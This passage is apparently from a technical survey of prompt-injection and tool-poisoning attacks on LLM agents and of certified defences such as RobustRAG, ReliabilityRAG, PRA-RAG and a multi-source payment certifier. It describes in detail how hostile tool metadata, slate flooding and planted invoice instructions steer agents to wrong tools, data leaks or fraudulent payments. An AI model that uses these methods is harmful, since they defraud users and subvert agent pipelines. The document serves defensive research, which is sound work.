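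Other attackers add a tool of their own. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated new tools whose metadata was valid and contained no hidden commands. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its existing tools, agents called the new tools in 81 to 95 per cent of cases across four models. Without this knowledge, the success rate was 83 per cent on Gemma-3 27B but only 39 per cent on Qwen-2.5 32B and 23 per cent on GPT-4o-mini.

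ToolHijacker, the attack in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, needed only one new entry in a library of 9,650 tools, and the attacker could not see the library or the models. The retriever put the entry on its shortlist of five in 95 to 97 per cent of cases, and eight different selectors then chose it 70 to 96 per cent of the time. One part of the entry's description targets the retriever and another targets the selector. In a test against GPT-4o, the retrieval part alone put the tool on every shortlist but got it selected in at most 5 per cent of cases, while the complete description got it selected in at least 95 per cent. The entries were about as long as legitimate ones, so a length limit would not have kept them out.

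A radius large enough to cover such an entry also covers changes after which no correct selector can keep its answer. If the entry has 40 tokens, a certificate for 40 inserted or substituted tokens anywhere in the prompt would also cover replacing all nine words of the user's request. Even if the request is protected from changes, 40 substitutions are enough to make the genuine booking tool's description describe something else. The Human Bound rules out any radius large enough for one new tool, unless the certificate also specifies which text the attacker can change.

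### The list of answers can change

An attacker who adds a tool gives the pipeline a new possible answer. That tool had no votes and no score before the attack, so the defender could not have measured the right tool's lead over it.

An attack can also push the right tool off the slate. Because the slate has only N places, a very small difference in score can decide whether a tool reaches the selector. Suppose N is ten, the genuine booking tool is tenth with a score of 0.712, and the attacker's tool is eleventh with 0.711. If one synonym raises the attacker's score by 0.002, the two tools change places. Even a perfect selector cannot correct the mistake, because it receives neither the genuine tool nor any sign that the scores were close.

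SEEM shows how much edits alone can change a tool's rank. For queries where the target tool competed with similar ones, a retriever built on an OpenAI embedding model ranked the target first 13 per cent of the time before the attack and 59 per cent after it. The target appeared in the top five 82 per cent of the time before the attack and 96 per cent after it. Making a tool appear for unrelated requests was much harder. Over all queries, the same retriever put the edited tool in the top five less than 1 per cent of the time.

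In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) studied an attacker who fills the entire slate. They used a slate of five and a version of the ToolBench catalogue with 11,759 tools. For each of ten tasks, the attacker used 100 sample requests to write a set of tools that together lay close to all 100 requests in the retriever's vector space. The evaluation used 50 other requests for the same task. The attacker added 145 tools on average, about 1.2 per cent of the catalogue, and filled all five places for 91 per cent of requests. Selectors chose an attacker's tool in 95 to 96 per cent of cases.

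The small percentage understates the effort the attack requires. Each set of 145 tools covers one task, so hiding the legitimate tools for ten unrelated tasks would take roughly ten sets. Adding 200 untargeted tools succeeded in at most 1 per cent of cases. But Jawad and Brunel consider hundreds of entries realistic in open registries that require only a free account or a cheap domain name. They do not extend this claim to vetted company catalogues.

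A better selector cannot choose a tool that is missing from its slate. It can only refuse to choose, as GPT-4o sometimes did. In a smaller catalogue with 30 added tools, the attacker filled the slate for 90.2 per cent of requests but won only 87.8 per cent of selections. Such a refusal counts as a failure under a specification that requires the right tool, but as correct under one that permits abstention.

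For retrieval, a limit on the number of added tools works better than a limit on words. If the retriever scores each tool separately, k new tools can push an honest tool down by at most k places, whatever text they contain. A tool that ranks r-th in the original pool is therefore certain to stay on the slate if

$$r+k\le N.$$

In the booking case, with a slate of ten and a corruption budget of five, calendar.book_room stays on the slate if it originally ranked fifth or better. The argument requires no noise, samples or limit on the length of an entry. It covers only the tool's presence on the slate, so TimeBridge Pro can be on the same slate and still be selected. It also assumes that adding a tool leaves the honest tools' scores unchanged, which is false for keyword methods that weight a word by its rarity in the pool.

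The same rule explains why ToolFlood works, since 145 is far larger than five. An attacker needs more tools to fill a longer slate. Sets that Jawad and Brunel built to fill five places filled all ten places of a longer slate for 52 per cent of requests, and raising this to 82 per cent took 311 tools. But a single hostile tool can get into a longer slate more easily. In one test, the version of ToolHijacker that works without access to a model's internals reached the slate 89 per cent of the time when the slate had one place and every time when it had more than three.

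Jawad and Brunel also tested six defences with 100 added tools. A filter for injected instructions had no effect, because the added tools contained none. The strongest defence allowed each publisher at most two places on the slate. When all the hostile tools were in one account, the attacker never filled the slate, and its share of selections fell from 85 to 41 per cent. At two places each, three accounts would be enough to fill all five places again, so this defence depends on how well the registry checks who is behind each account.

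### Several tools can be right

An image certificate usually proves that the output stays the same. In MetaTool, a benchmark of 199 tools also used in the ToolHijacker tests, each target task has four or five correct tools. Switching from one suitable weather service to another does not harm the user, so a certificate that forbids the switch is too strict. The certificate should prove that the selected tool belongs to an acceptable set.

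That property would not cover the harm in ToolTweak, where all five tools could do the job. Every selection of the promoted tool counts as correct, even when its share of selections rises from 20 to 82 per cent and its competitors lose most of their users. Because the harm cannot be seen in any single query, a certificate against this kind of manipulation would have to bound each tool's share over many queries.

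*Attractive Metadata Attack* shows a different gap, in certificates that cover only task completion. The hostile tools asked for personal data as arguments, and the agents often supplied it while finishing the user's task. On Gemma-3 27B, the agent completed 98 per cent of tasks and called the attacker's tool in 96 per cent of cases, so both happened in at least 94 per cent of runs. Such a certificate would hold in those runs even when the agent leaked the data. The specification must also state which calls the agent must not make and which data it must not send.

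### Where a limit on edits does fit

Bounded-edit certificates are still useful for components where ordinary software can enforce the edit limit, and a tool pipeline has some components of this kind.

The simplest case is a classifier that reads one short field, such as a program that assigns each tool to a category based on a title of at most eight tokens. If the publisher can alter two of those tokens, a certificate of radius two covers every change the publisher can make to the title. If the publisher can write the whole title, the radius has to be eight, which the Human Bound rules out for any classifier that responds to meaning. The defender needs no smoothing for a field with a closed list of values, such as a privilege level of "read", "write" or "administrator". If the selector is deterministic and only the levels of two tools can change, the defender can run all nine combinations.

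A limit on changed words is also reasonable for edits to a listing that someone has already vetted. A registry could accept small revisions automatically and send larger ones back for review. A certificate could then show that no automatically accepted revision changes the selector's choice for a given request and slate. The certificate would cover edits like SEEM's if they stayed within the limit.

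The registry would have to compare each revision with the text that the reviewer approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a publisher could change 20 words in ten weeks by changing two a week. The certificate would also have to cover the combined edits of all publishers on the slate. With ten tools and two permitted changes each, the selector's prompt could differ in 20 words, four times the radius of five in the masking example.

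A certificate that only limits the number of changed words would not cover a new listing, a change in the candidate tools because the retriever ranks the revised text differently, or a change to the code behind an unchanged description. It would also require the selector to keep its old choice when an honest publisher changes "supports recurring bookings" to "excludes recurring bookings". That one-word edit makes a different tool the right choice for a user who wants a weekly meeting.

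## Reading retrieved texts separately and voting on the answer

The rule r + k ≤ N keeps an honest text on the slate, but a hostile text in the same prompt can still change how the model reads the honest one. A defender can avoid this by putting the two in separate prompts. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Its defence, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups and asks the model to answer from each group alone, so a hostile passage can change only its own group's answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

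The attacker in the proof can write up to k of the N retrieved passages, with any length and wording, and place them at any rank. The attacker also knows the defence, the model's weights and the question.

### Why a lead of more than 2k votes is safe

Suppose each passage forms its own group and the program counts the answers as votes. Without an attack, answer a gets v_a votes and a rival b gets v_b. An attacker who rewrites one passage can at most take one vote from a and give it to b. After k rewrites, the new counts v′ therefore satisfy

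$$v'_a-v'_b\;\ge\;(v_a-k)-(v_b+k)=(v_a-v_b)-2k.$$

If answer a leads every rival by more than 2k votes, it still wins. At a lead of exactly 2k, the attacker can force a tie. An answer the attacker invents starts with no votes and can reach at most k, so the proof doesn't need a fixed list of rivals.

An attacker who can only add passages has less power, because the k new passages displace only the k lowest-ranked ones. RobustRAG's certificate for this attack counts only the votes from the remaining N − k passages and requires a lead of more than k, because the new passages can give a rival at most k votes. Any answer that satisfies the 2k rule also meets this condition, since leaving out k votes shrinks a lead by at most k.

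Suppose that, for the question "Which floor is the large meeting room on?", six of ten passages support the third floor, two support the fourth, and two contain no answer. The table gives the worst vote the attacker can force.

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites any k passages | 5 to 3, certified | 4 to 4, not certified |
| Adds k passages, pushing out ones with no answer | 6 to 3, certified | 6 to 4, certified |
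| Adds k passages, pushing out ones for the third floor | 5 to 3, certified | 4 to 4, not certified |

Even a unanimous vote of ten is safe only up to k = 4.

The 2k rule also works on a live query, when the pipeline cannot detect whether someone has tampered with its passages. If an attacker altered at most k passages, an answer that leads by more than 2k votes would also have won without the attack. The answer may still be false, because unaltered passages can be wrong.

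Larger groups give the model more context for each answer, but they complicate the proof. If six passages are grouped in pairs, one malicious passage inserted at the top shifts every later passage by one place, so none of the original pairs remains. Xiang and colleagues therefore check every position where the attacker could insert passages and keep the worst result.

### Combining answers in free text

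Simple voting fails when the model writes its own answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different votes. RobustRAG has two methods for this case.

The keyword method extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts each once per answer. It drops those with counts below a threshold, and the model answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. For short answers, the threshold is 20 per cent of the number of groups that gave an answer, up to three. With ten answers, the threshold is two, so the method drops a word that appears only in one hostile passage.

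To certify a query against one added passage, the program sorts the keywords from the untouched passages by number of mentions. In this example, words with two or more mentions are always kept. Words with one mention are kept only if the added passage repeats them, so the attacker decides whether each one is kept. The program runs the model on every combination of these words and records the worst answer. If there are more than 15 of them, it skips these runs and counts the query as uncertified, since 15 words already produce 32,768 combinations.

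The argument works only if the threshold is greater than k. Under the settings above, the threshold falls to one when five or fewer passages yield an answer, and a single invented word then passes. The published pseudocode doesn't check for this case. Unless the code used to produce the results does, some of the certified figures for short answers may be too high.

The decoding method combines the passages one token at a time. For each passage separately, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adds up each token's probabilities across passages. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so k added passages can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most k. If the top token leads by more than a margin η, the program outputs it. Otherwise, the program outputs the token that the model would choose without any passages.

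For short answers, the margin η is zero, and the certificate requires the leading token to be more than k ahead at every step. A larger margin works better for long texts. With η = 4 and k = 1, a gap above 5 always produces the leading token, and a gap of 3 or less always produces the token from the model's own memory. For gaps in between, the attacker can choose between these two tokens but cannot introduce a third. The certification program follows both branches and scores every text that could result.

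### RobustRAG's clean and certified results

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten Google results per question and certified robustness against one added passage. They used 100 questions per dataset and 50 requests for biographies. Each cell below gives, in order, the model's score without retrieval, RobustRAG's clean score and its certified score, all rounded. The multiple-choice results use voting, and the rest use keywords.

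| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news), multiple choice | 9 / 81 / 71 | 21 / 78 / 69 | 8 / 76 / 70 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 8 / 71 / 38 | 2 / 64 / 34 | 2 / 56 / 38 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 30 / 61 / 26 | 10 / 56 / 31 | 25 / 54 / 37 |
| Biographies | 59 / 65 / 47 | 20 / 62 / 46 | 13 / 59 / 24 |

For the question-answering tasks, the certificate guarantees that the reference answer appears in the output, whatever the added passage contains. For biographies, it covers a quality score out of 100 given by a language model acting as judge.

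The proof gives a much weaker guarantee for short free-text answers than for multiple choice. On RealtimeQA, Mistral's clean accuracy is only ten points lower with short answers, but its certified accuracy is 33 points lower. Part of this gap probably arises because the proof underestimates Mistral's robustness. In two actual attacks on the short-answer version, Mistral's accuracy was 72 per cent, well above the certified 38 per cent.

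A model that reads no passages can't be misled by them, so its score without retrieval is also guaranteed. For Mistral, that score is higher than RobustRAG's certified score on Natural Questions (30 against 26) and on biographies (59 against 47). The decoding method raises the certified scores to 29 and 51, still below the scores without retrieval. In these two cases RobustRAG's benefit is its better clean performance, and a user who cared only about the guarantee would do better without retrieval. On RealtimeQA the guarantee is worth having because the models know few of the answers.

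The defence barely reduces clean accuracy in some settings but reduces it a lot in others. On RealtimeQA short answers with Mistral, an ordinary pipeline scored 69 per cent and RobustRAG 71. With GPT-3.5, the ordinary pipeline scored 65 per cent and RobustRAG 56.

A version of the decoding method with a smaller margin produced better biographies, with a clean score of 71 for Mistral. Its reported certified score of 46 is an estimate, because Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 of the possible texts when there were too many to check. The sample may have missed the worst text, so 46 may overstate the guarantee.

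Certified accuracy also falls as the attacker gains power. If the attacker can rewrite any one passage instead of adding one, Mistral's certified accuracy drops from 71 to 59 per cent on multiple choice and from 38 to 28 per cent on short answers. On multiple choice, it stays above 50 per cent when the attacker adds three passages and reaches zero when the attacker adds five.

The number of hostile passages that voting can tolerate in practice is often lower than half of N, because only passages with useful information can outvote hostile ones. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found that an average of 26 per cent of retrieved documents on RealtimeQA and 31 per cent on Natural Questions contained the true answer word for word. Out of ten documents that is about three, so three hostile documents could tie the vote.

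### Selecting documents that do not contradict each other

Reducing long answers to keywords loses information, and Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG to avoid this. The model again answers from each document alone, but the program uses these answers only to decide which documents to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, favoring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The language model then reads the selected documents together.

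If the contradiction checker never errs and all honest documents agree, the proof is short. The N − k honest documents form a set without contradictions. A hostile document contradicts every honest one, so any contradiction-free set that includes it contains only hostile documents and has at most k members. As long as k is less than half of N, the program selects exactly the honest documents.

A second theorem allows for some of the mistakes that real checkers make. If at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and the error rates are low enough, the probability of selecting a hostile document shrinks exponentially as N grows. The theorem certifies the selection of documents, not the answer that the model then writes.

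The theorem's conditions are hard to meet when there are few documents. With ten documents, two of them hostile, the checker must report false contradictions in fewer than 6.25 per cent of honest pairs. Shen and colleagues' checker mislabels about 9 per cent of ordinary test pairs and 30 per cent of deliberately difficult ones, although only some of those errors are false contradictions. The theorem also applies only when N is "large enough", so it gives no probability for ten documents. Shen and colleagues simulated that case with assumed error rates and found that hostile documents rarely got through until there were more than about three.

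Both the theorem and the simulations treat the checker's errors as independent. An attacker can break this assumption, because the program compares one hostile answer with every honest answer, and wording that fools the checker once will probably fool it again. Shen and colleagues describe such an attack themselves. If the true answer is A and the attacker wants B, the hostile document leads the model to answer "A or B", which the checker rarely flags as contradicting A.

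ReliabilityRAG did well in the paper's tests, especially on long texts. With GPT-4o-mini and a prompt injection in the top-ranked of ten documents, its biographies scored 78 out of 100, compared with 60 for RobustRAG's keyword method. These scores come from particular attacks, so they are not certified.

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples of documents, weighted towards higher ranks, and applies the same selection to the answers from these samples. In a worked example, hostile documents hold 10 per cent of the total weight and the program draws 20 samples of two documents each. The probability that at least half of the samples are clean is then at least 97.9 per cent. This becomes a guarantee for the whole method only if the selection step never fails when most samples are clean.

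How many hostile documents fit into 10 per cent of the total weight depends on their rank. In the tests with 50 documents, each document had 90 per cent of the weight of the one above it, so the top document had about 10 per cent of the total, slightly more than the bottom 28 combined. On RealtimeQA with Mistral, a hostile document at rank 1 produced the attacker's answer for about 22 per cent of questions, compared with about 1 per cent at rank 50.

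### Bounding a distance instead of an answer

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines texts before the model answers, instead of collecting a separate answer for each. Given eight retrieved texts, for example, it forms every subset of three and represents each subset as a vector. It then finds the subset whose vector is closest to the majority of the others, averages the vectors of its three texts and passes the average to the model.

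The method needs more than half of the subsets to be free of hostile text. Eight retrieved texts form 56 subsets of three. One hostile text leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the method tolerates one hostile text among the eight.

The certificate bounds the angle by which an attacker can move the vector of the selected subset. To compute it, the program finds the smallest distance from the selected subset that covers enough subsets to leave a majority of all subsets after removing every one the attacker could affect. With eight texts, one of them hostile, it must cover 50 of the 56 subsets. The program then triples this distance to allow for approximation.

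The resulting bounds are loose. Across three question-answering datasets, the average bound under attack was between about 70 and 89 degrees for Mistral-7B and between 99 and 134 degrees for Vicuna-7B. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure. Even a small angle would not prove the model gives the same answer, because no theorem connects the angle to the output.

The guarantee that the program selects clean text also depends on the assumption that every subset containing a hostile text lies outside the region of the vector space where most clean subsets lie. Tan and colleagues call this condition necessary in their appendix, although they write in their main text that they don't require hostile and clean texts to be strictly separated in that space. An attacker who closely imitates the honest passages is trying to violate this condition.

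Some of the reported distances also fall outside the theorem. In a test with 20 texts, 20 per cent of them hostile, just under half of the subsets of three were clean (560 of 1,140). For larger collections, the program saves time by examining a random sample of at least 200 subsets. Tan and colleagues prove that this sampling is unlikely to overestimate the true radius, but a safety bound needs a guarantee against underestimating it. In practice, they found that the differences were typically less than 3 per cent.

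PRA-RAG was effective against the attacks it was tested on. On Natural Questions with Mistral and one hostile text in eight, the attack succeeded for 1 per cent of questions with PRA-RAG, 9 per cent with RobustRAG and 46 per cent without a defence. PRA-RAG's accuracy was slightly lower than RobustRAG's (62 against 66 per cent).

### Questions that need two passages, and extra computing time

Reading passages separately works badly when no single passage contains the answer. For example, one page may state that the design team works on the fourth floor, and another that the fourth floor's large room is called Maple. A model asked to name the large room on the design team's floor can't answer from either page alone, so neither page produces a vote. Putting passages into larger groups helps only if both pages are in the same group. ReliabilityRAG reads its selected documents together, but in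 the tests it first discarded every document that the model could not answer from on its own.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and running the defence on each. Tan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a dataset built to require several passages. Without an attack, accuracy rose from 55 to 57 per cent with Mistral but fell from 55 to 44 per cent with Vicuna. A model can sometimes supply a missing fact from memory, which may explain why the loss was not larger.

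The extra model calls add less time than one might expect from their number, because each reads only a short text. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary pipeline with ten passages. In Tan and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG took about 26 seconds per question and PRA-RAG about 6. PRA-RAG slows down quickly as the number of subsets grows, and with 16 texts it took over a minute unless it sampled them.

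### When one attacker publishes many passages

All of these guarantees take k as given. Xiang and colleagues justify a small k by arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a trusted search engine. Their proof covers how the model reads the results, but not the search that produced them. An attacker who gets six pages into the top ten has six votes, even if all six contain the same sentence, and reading the pages separately does not reveal that they share an author.

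The two defences also disagree on whether a high rank is evidence of honesty. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because they assume attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues rely on it because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting pages designed to rank highly. Their reasoning is plausible for web search but much weaker for a tool registry, where the retriever scores text that the publisher wrote. If an attack such as ToolFlood fills every retrieved position with malicious tools, voting among them cannot recover an honest one.

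Bad passages can outnumber good ones even without an attacker. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) built a test collection with twelve corrupted versions of every clean document, to imitate an unchecked knowledge base. About 79 per cent of the retrieved passages were corrupted. At that rate, about four of every five passages voting would be corrupted. If those four agreed on a wrong answer, it would win by three votes, and a pipeline that assumed k = 1 would accept that lead as safe.

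Counting independent sources instead of passages in the budget would stop one publisher from casting many votes, but a fact with only one source could then never lead by more than 2k votes.

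## Certifying an action from several independent sources

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count independent sources instead of passages and certify an action instead of an answer. In their main example, an agent pays an invoice by filling in three fields (payee, amount and account) from documents such as a purchase order, the invoice and a bank's reply. An attacker can add text to the invoice that leads the language model to report the attacker's account number, and the company may not get its money back once the agent has paid.

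The model reads each source in a separate call, as in RobustRAG, and reports the value it finds for each field. A program called the certifier then accepts a value only if no other value could be true when at most k sources are corrupted. The agent pays if the certifier accepts every field. Otherwise the certifier abstains and a person decides.

Here k is the number of control domains, meaning parties such as a bank or a supplier that an attacker would have to compromise separately. An attacker who compromises a domain can issue any number of records from it, with any content. The proof assumes that every other domain reports the true value and that nobody can forge a record in another domain's name.

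The operation, the transaction it belongs to, the sources that count and the maximum payment are fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text. Pandey and colleagues call this fixed part the obligation skeleton. The documents can only fill in values that the skeleton leaves open.

### Acting only when one answer is possible

An action is feasible if it fits the skeleton and k or fewer corrupted domains could account for every record that disagrees with it. The theorem applies to certifiers that must never execute a wrong action within the budget. Such a certifier may execute an action if and only if no other action is feasible.

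Suppose that a payment to Alder and a payment to Birch are both feasible. The proof compares two worlds in which the certifier receives the same records. In one, Alder is the right payee and the attacker has corrupted the domains that disagree. In the other, Birch is the right payee and the attacker has corrupted a different set of domains. The certifier therefore makes the same decision in both worlds, and any payment is wrong in at least one of them, so it has to abstain. If only the payment to Alder is feasible, Alder is the right payee in every world that fits the records and the attacker's budget, so paying Alder is safe.

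It follows that no certifier with the same evidence and guarantee can act where this one abstains. A user who wants fewer abstentions has to assume a smaller k or find more evidence.

For N sources in separate domains, the condition comes down to counting. A value is feasible if at most k sources disagree with it, which means that at least N − k sources support it. The true value always has that much support, because the attacker can change at most k sources. A false value has at most k supporters, all of them corrupted, so it stays below the threshold whenever

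$$k<N-k,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N>2k.$$

The table shows the worst vote split an attacker can force, with votes for the true value first. The certifier's assumed k equals the number of sources the attacker controls.

| Sources | Attacker controls one | Attacker controls two |
|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 1 to 1, abstains | 0 to 2, abstains |
| N = 3 | 2 to 1, accepts the true value | 1 to 2, abstains |
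| N = 5 | 4 to 1, accepts the true value | 3 to 2, accepts the true value |

With three sources and k = 2, a value needs only one vote to be feasible, so the certifier cannot choose between the two reported values. Wrongly setting k = 1 would have made it accept the false value, which has two votes.

RobustRAG has a stricter rule for a live query, requiring a lead of more than 2k votes, which a 2-to-1 result doesn't have. RobustRAG allows honest passages to disagree, whereas Pandey and colleagues assume that honest sources all report the truth. Under the worst attack, the true value leads by N − 2k votes, so a lead above 2k requires N > 4k, or five sources instead of three for k = 1.

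The smaller requirement leaves less room for honest mistakes. If an attacker corrupts one of three sources and an outdated record happens to match the attacker's value, the false value wins 2 to 1 and the certifier accepts it.

### A correct payment or only no wrong payment

Pandey and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. Exact-value tolerance means that the certifier returns the correct value whatever the attacker does within the budget, which requires N > 2k. Safety with abstention means that the certifier either returns the correct value or abstains. This needs fewer sources because the certifier can require all N to agree, so a wrong value gets through only if the attacker corrupts every source.

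Requiring two sources to agree prevents a wrong payment when the attacker controls only one of them. But the attacker can still block the payment by making that source disagree, and only a third source would prevent this.

Some fields don't have several sources. For the amount, the certifier checks that the invoice doesn't exceed the authorised order by more than a tolerance, so an attacker can still inflate the bill up to that limit. The account number often comes from a single document. The certifier accepts it only if the bank confirms that the account belongs to the payee and the account is on a list the company approved earlier. The bank's register and the approved list are trusted anchors, which the proof assumes the attacker can't alter. The theorem implies that a field with a single source needs an anchor whenever k is at least one, because that source may be corrupted, in which case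 any other value is also feasible.

The certifier that Pandey and colleagues built decides each field separately, so it abstains somewhat more often than the theorem requires. Suppose that at most one source is corrupted (k = 1) and that sources A and B disagree about the payee. If two other sources contradict the amount that A gives, then A must be the corrupted source and B must be right about the payee. A certifier that considered both fields together could make the payment, but this one abstains because A and B are tied on the payee.

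### Counting sources that can fail together

Three records are worth three votes only if an attacker has to corrupt three parties to change them. For each record i, Pandey and colleagues therefore list the domains D_i that could each remove the record if an attacker corrupted them. They then count independent sources as

$$m=\min\{\,|X| : X\cap D_i\neq\varnothing\text{ for every record }i\,\},$$

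the size of the smallest set of domains that includes at least one from every list. Mathematicians call such a set a minimum hitting set. If three countries copy a United Nations sanctions listing, each record depends on its own country and on the United Nations. Corrupting the United Nations alone removes all three, so m is one.

A less obvious case is confirming which source repository an npm package comes from (npm is the main public registry for JavaScript code). The registry's entry names a repository, a signed build record also names one, and the repository's own files name the package. GitHub both produces the build record and hosts the repository, so the smallest hitting set is npm and GitHub, and m is two. A certifier that counted three votes would wrongly certify the result against one corruption, since a single compromise on the GitHub side would outvote npm by 2 to 1.

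A compromised domain can issue several original records, so the certifier gives each domain one vote, however many records it issues. In a simulation with two sources, a certifier that counted each original record separately accepted a false value after one compromised domain issued two of them. When each domain had one vote, the certifier abstained.

Overstating the count m can be dangerous because it also overstates the guarantee. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard in general, although real cases tend to be small. A quick method that returns a slightly larger set overstates m. Treating records of unknown origin as independent does too, so Pandey and colleagues recommend assigning them all to one shared domain.

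### How often enough sources exist

Sanctions lists suit this method because several authorities can designate the same person or company. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 sanctioned entities in OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists. After they merged authorities from the same jurisdiction or body into a single issuing domain, 74.6 per cent of entities had one domain, 25.4 per cent had two or more, and 14.9 per cent had three or more. Without the merging, 22.7 per cent would have appeared to have three or more.

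These figures are upper limits, because authorities in different countries may rely on the same original information. At most about 15 per cent of the entities could therefore have the three independent sources needed to guarantee a correct value when one is corrupted. For three-quarters of the entities, a single corrupted authority could change the answer.

The team checked 450 npm packages, all dependencies of twenty widely used ones. About 16 per cent appeared to have all three witnesses to their source repository, but none did once the two GitHub records were counted as one. On PyPI, the registry for Python code, 32 per cent of 300 packages appeared to have three, and again none did. Two witnesses are still enough for safety if the certifier can abstain. When the team simulated a compromise of the npm registry, the certifier did not accept a malicious source for any of the 450 packages,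 while a program that trusted the registry accepted it every time.

For some packages, even a count of two may be too high. GitHub owns npm, and Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a feature that lets an automated job in a linked GitHub repository publish new versions of a package. Until GitHub fixed a flaw in this feature, an attacker could register a repository name that a maintainer had abandoned and publish that maintainer's package with a valid signed build record. Where controlling a package's repository also gives control of what npm distributes, one compromise may reach both witnesses, and m would fall to one.

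### Tests with five language models

Pandey and colleagues also ran the certifier with live models. Each model handled 80 payments, with five documents per payment. In 54 of the 80, one document contained a planted instruction to change the payee, the account or the amount. The certifier took a vote across five separate readings. For comparison, a naive agent read all five documents together and made whatever payment the model proposed.

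| Model | Followed the instruction when reading the altered document alone | Wrong payments by the naive agent, as a share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |

The certifier made no wrong payment with any of the models. On the 26 payments without an attack, it abstained needlessly only once, with Opus 4.8 (3.8 per cent). GPT-5.5's naive agent did better than its separate readings would suggest, probably because the four unaltered documents contradicted the altered one.

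Zero wrong payments in 54 attacks is weak evidence by itself. If the attacks were independent draws from one distribution, the result would rule out a failure rate above about 5.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the attacks were less varied than independent draws because they came from three families, and nobody refined them against the live models.

The theorem gives a stronger reason to expect few failures. With five sources and k = 1, a false value needs four votes, so the model would have to misread three honest documents in the same way, as well as follow the planted instruction. The test really checks the assumption that the model reads honest documents correctly, which matters because one model reads them all. In a further check, the team collected 654 readings of honest documents in each of six set-ups. No reading produced the attacker's value, and no two honest documents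 in the same case gave the same wrong value. Readings varied for a vendor name that contained Cyrillic letters, which caused a few needless abstentions with Haiku 4.5.

The team compared the certifier with two other defences in a separate run with 44 attacks and 36 clean payments per model. A defence based on information flow, which refuses any payment whose details come only from untrusted documents, made no payments. A policy monitor checked payments against approved vendors, known accounts and a spending limit. With Haiku 4.5, it had an unsafe rate of 18 per cent and completed 29 per cent of the payments correctly. The certifier made no unsafe payments and completed 98 per cent. It also paid every legitimate new payee, whereas the policy monitor refused them all.

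This comparison favours the certifier in one respect, because the team built the test around facts with several sources. They note that AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for planted instructions, provides only one source per fact, so a certifier of this kind would abstain throughout. The team also compared the certifier with reimplementations of the rival defences' basic logic, not the full systems. When only one document gives an account, the certifier's own rule means that it too would refuse a new payee who is not on the approved list.

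In a simulation without language models, the attacker had more freedom, including the ability to revise an attack after each refusal. The certifier made no unsafe payments across 2,000 simulated cases, while each of two simpler defences failed against at least one attack in every case. However, the certifier completed the correct payment only when the attacker substituted a different vendor. It abstained against the other five families of attack, such as an inflated amount or a new account.

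### Why the theorem does not certify the choice of a tool

The guarantee covers the values in an action whose type the skeleton has already fixed. In the booking case, if the skeleton named calendar.book_room, the certifier could check the room number or the cost code against several records. It could not establish that calendar.book_room was the right tool, because it takes the operation and the eligible sources as given. If a hostile document steers the agent to a different transaction, the certifier rejects that transaction without a vote because it doesn't match the skeleton.

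One could try to treat the tool itself as a field to certify, with a claim such as "TimeBridge Pro can book a meeting room". Pandey and colleagues don't apply their theorem to tool descriptions, so what follows is an inference from it. The claim about TimeBridge Pro has only one source, the publisher who wrote the tool's description. That description could be the same whether the publisher is honest and the tool works or the publisher is corrupt and the tool does nothing, so a certifier that reads only the description must abstain for any k ≥ 1.

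A longer list of candidate tools doesn't give any claim more sources, because each publisher describes only its own tool. Even if the defender assumes that only one publisher in the pool is corrupt, it could be any of them.

Public registries do not currently provide a second independent source either. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the public registry for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and found that none contained tool definitions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no near-duplicate tool descriptions by different authors in a random sample of 400 servers, which is consistent with each description normally having one author. Even matching descriptions would prove little, because one publisher can copy another's text.

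The assumption that honest sources report the truth is doubtful here too. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge whether 19,200 tool descriptions matched the code behind them, and found 9.93 per cent inconsistent. That figure includes some errors by the models, but outdated documentation can mislead a selector without any attacker.

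The theorem is more useful when applied to what tools return. An agent that needs an exchange rate could query three tools from separate publishers and accept a value that two of them report, assuming at most one is corrupt. The three would count as one source if they all took the rate from the same provider. This approach suits lookups better than actions such as booking a room, where using three tools could produce three bookings.

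### Possible anchors for tools

A certificate for the choice of a tool would need a trusted anchor, like the approved list in the payment example. A signed registry is an obvious candidate. The registry described in Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* checks that a publisher owns the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, but leaves code scanning to others. That check can establish who publishes calendar.book_room but not whether the tool works, and the publisher of TimeBridge Pro could pass it with a domain of its own.

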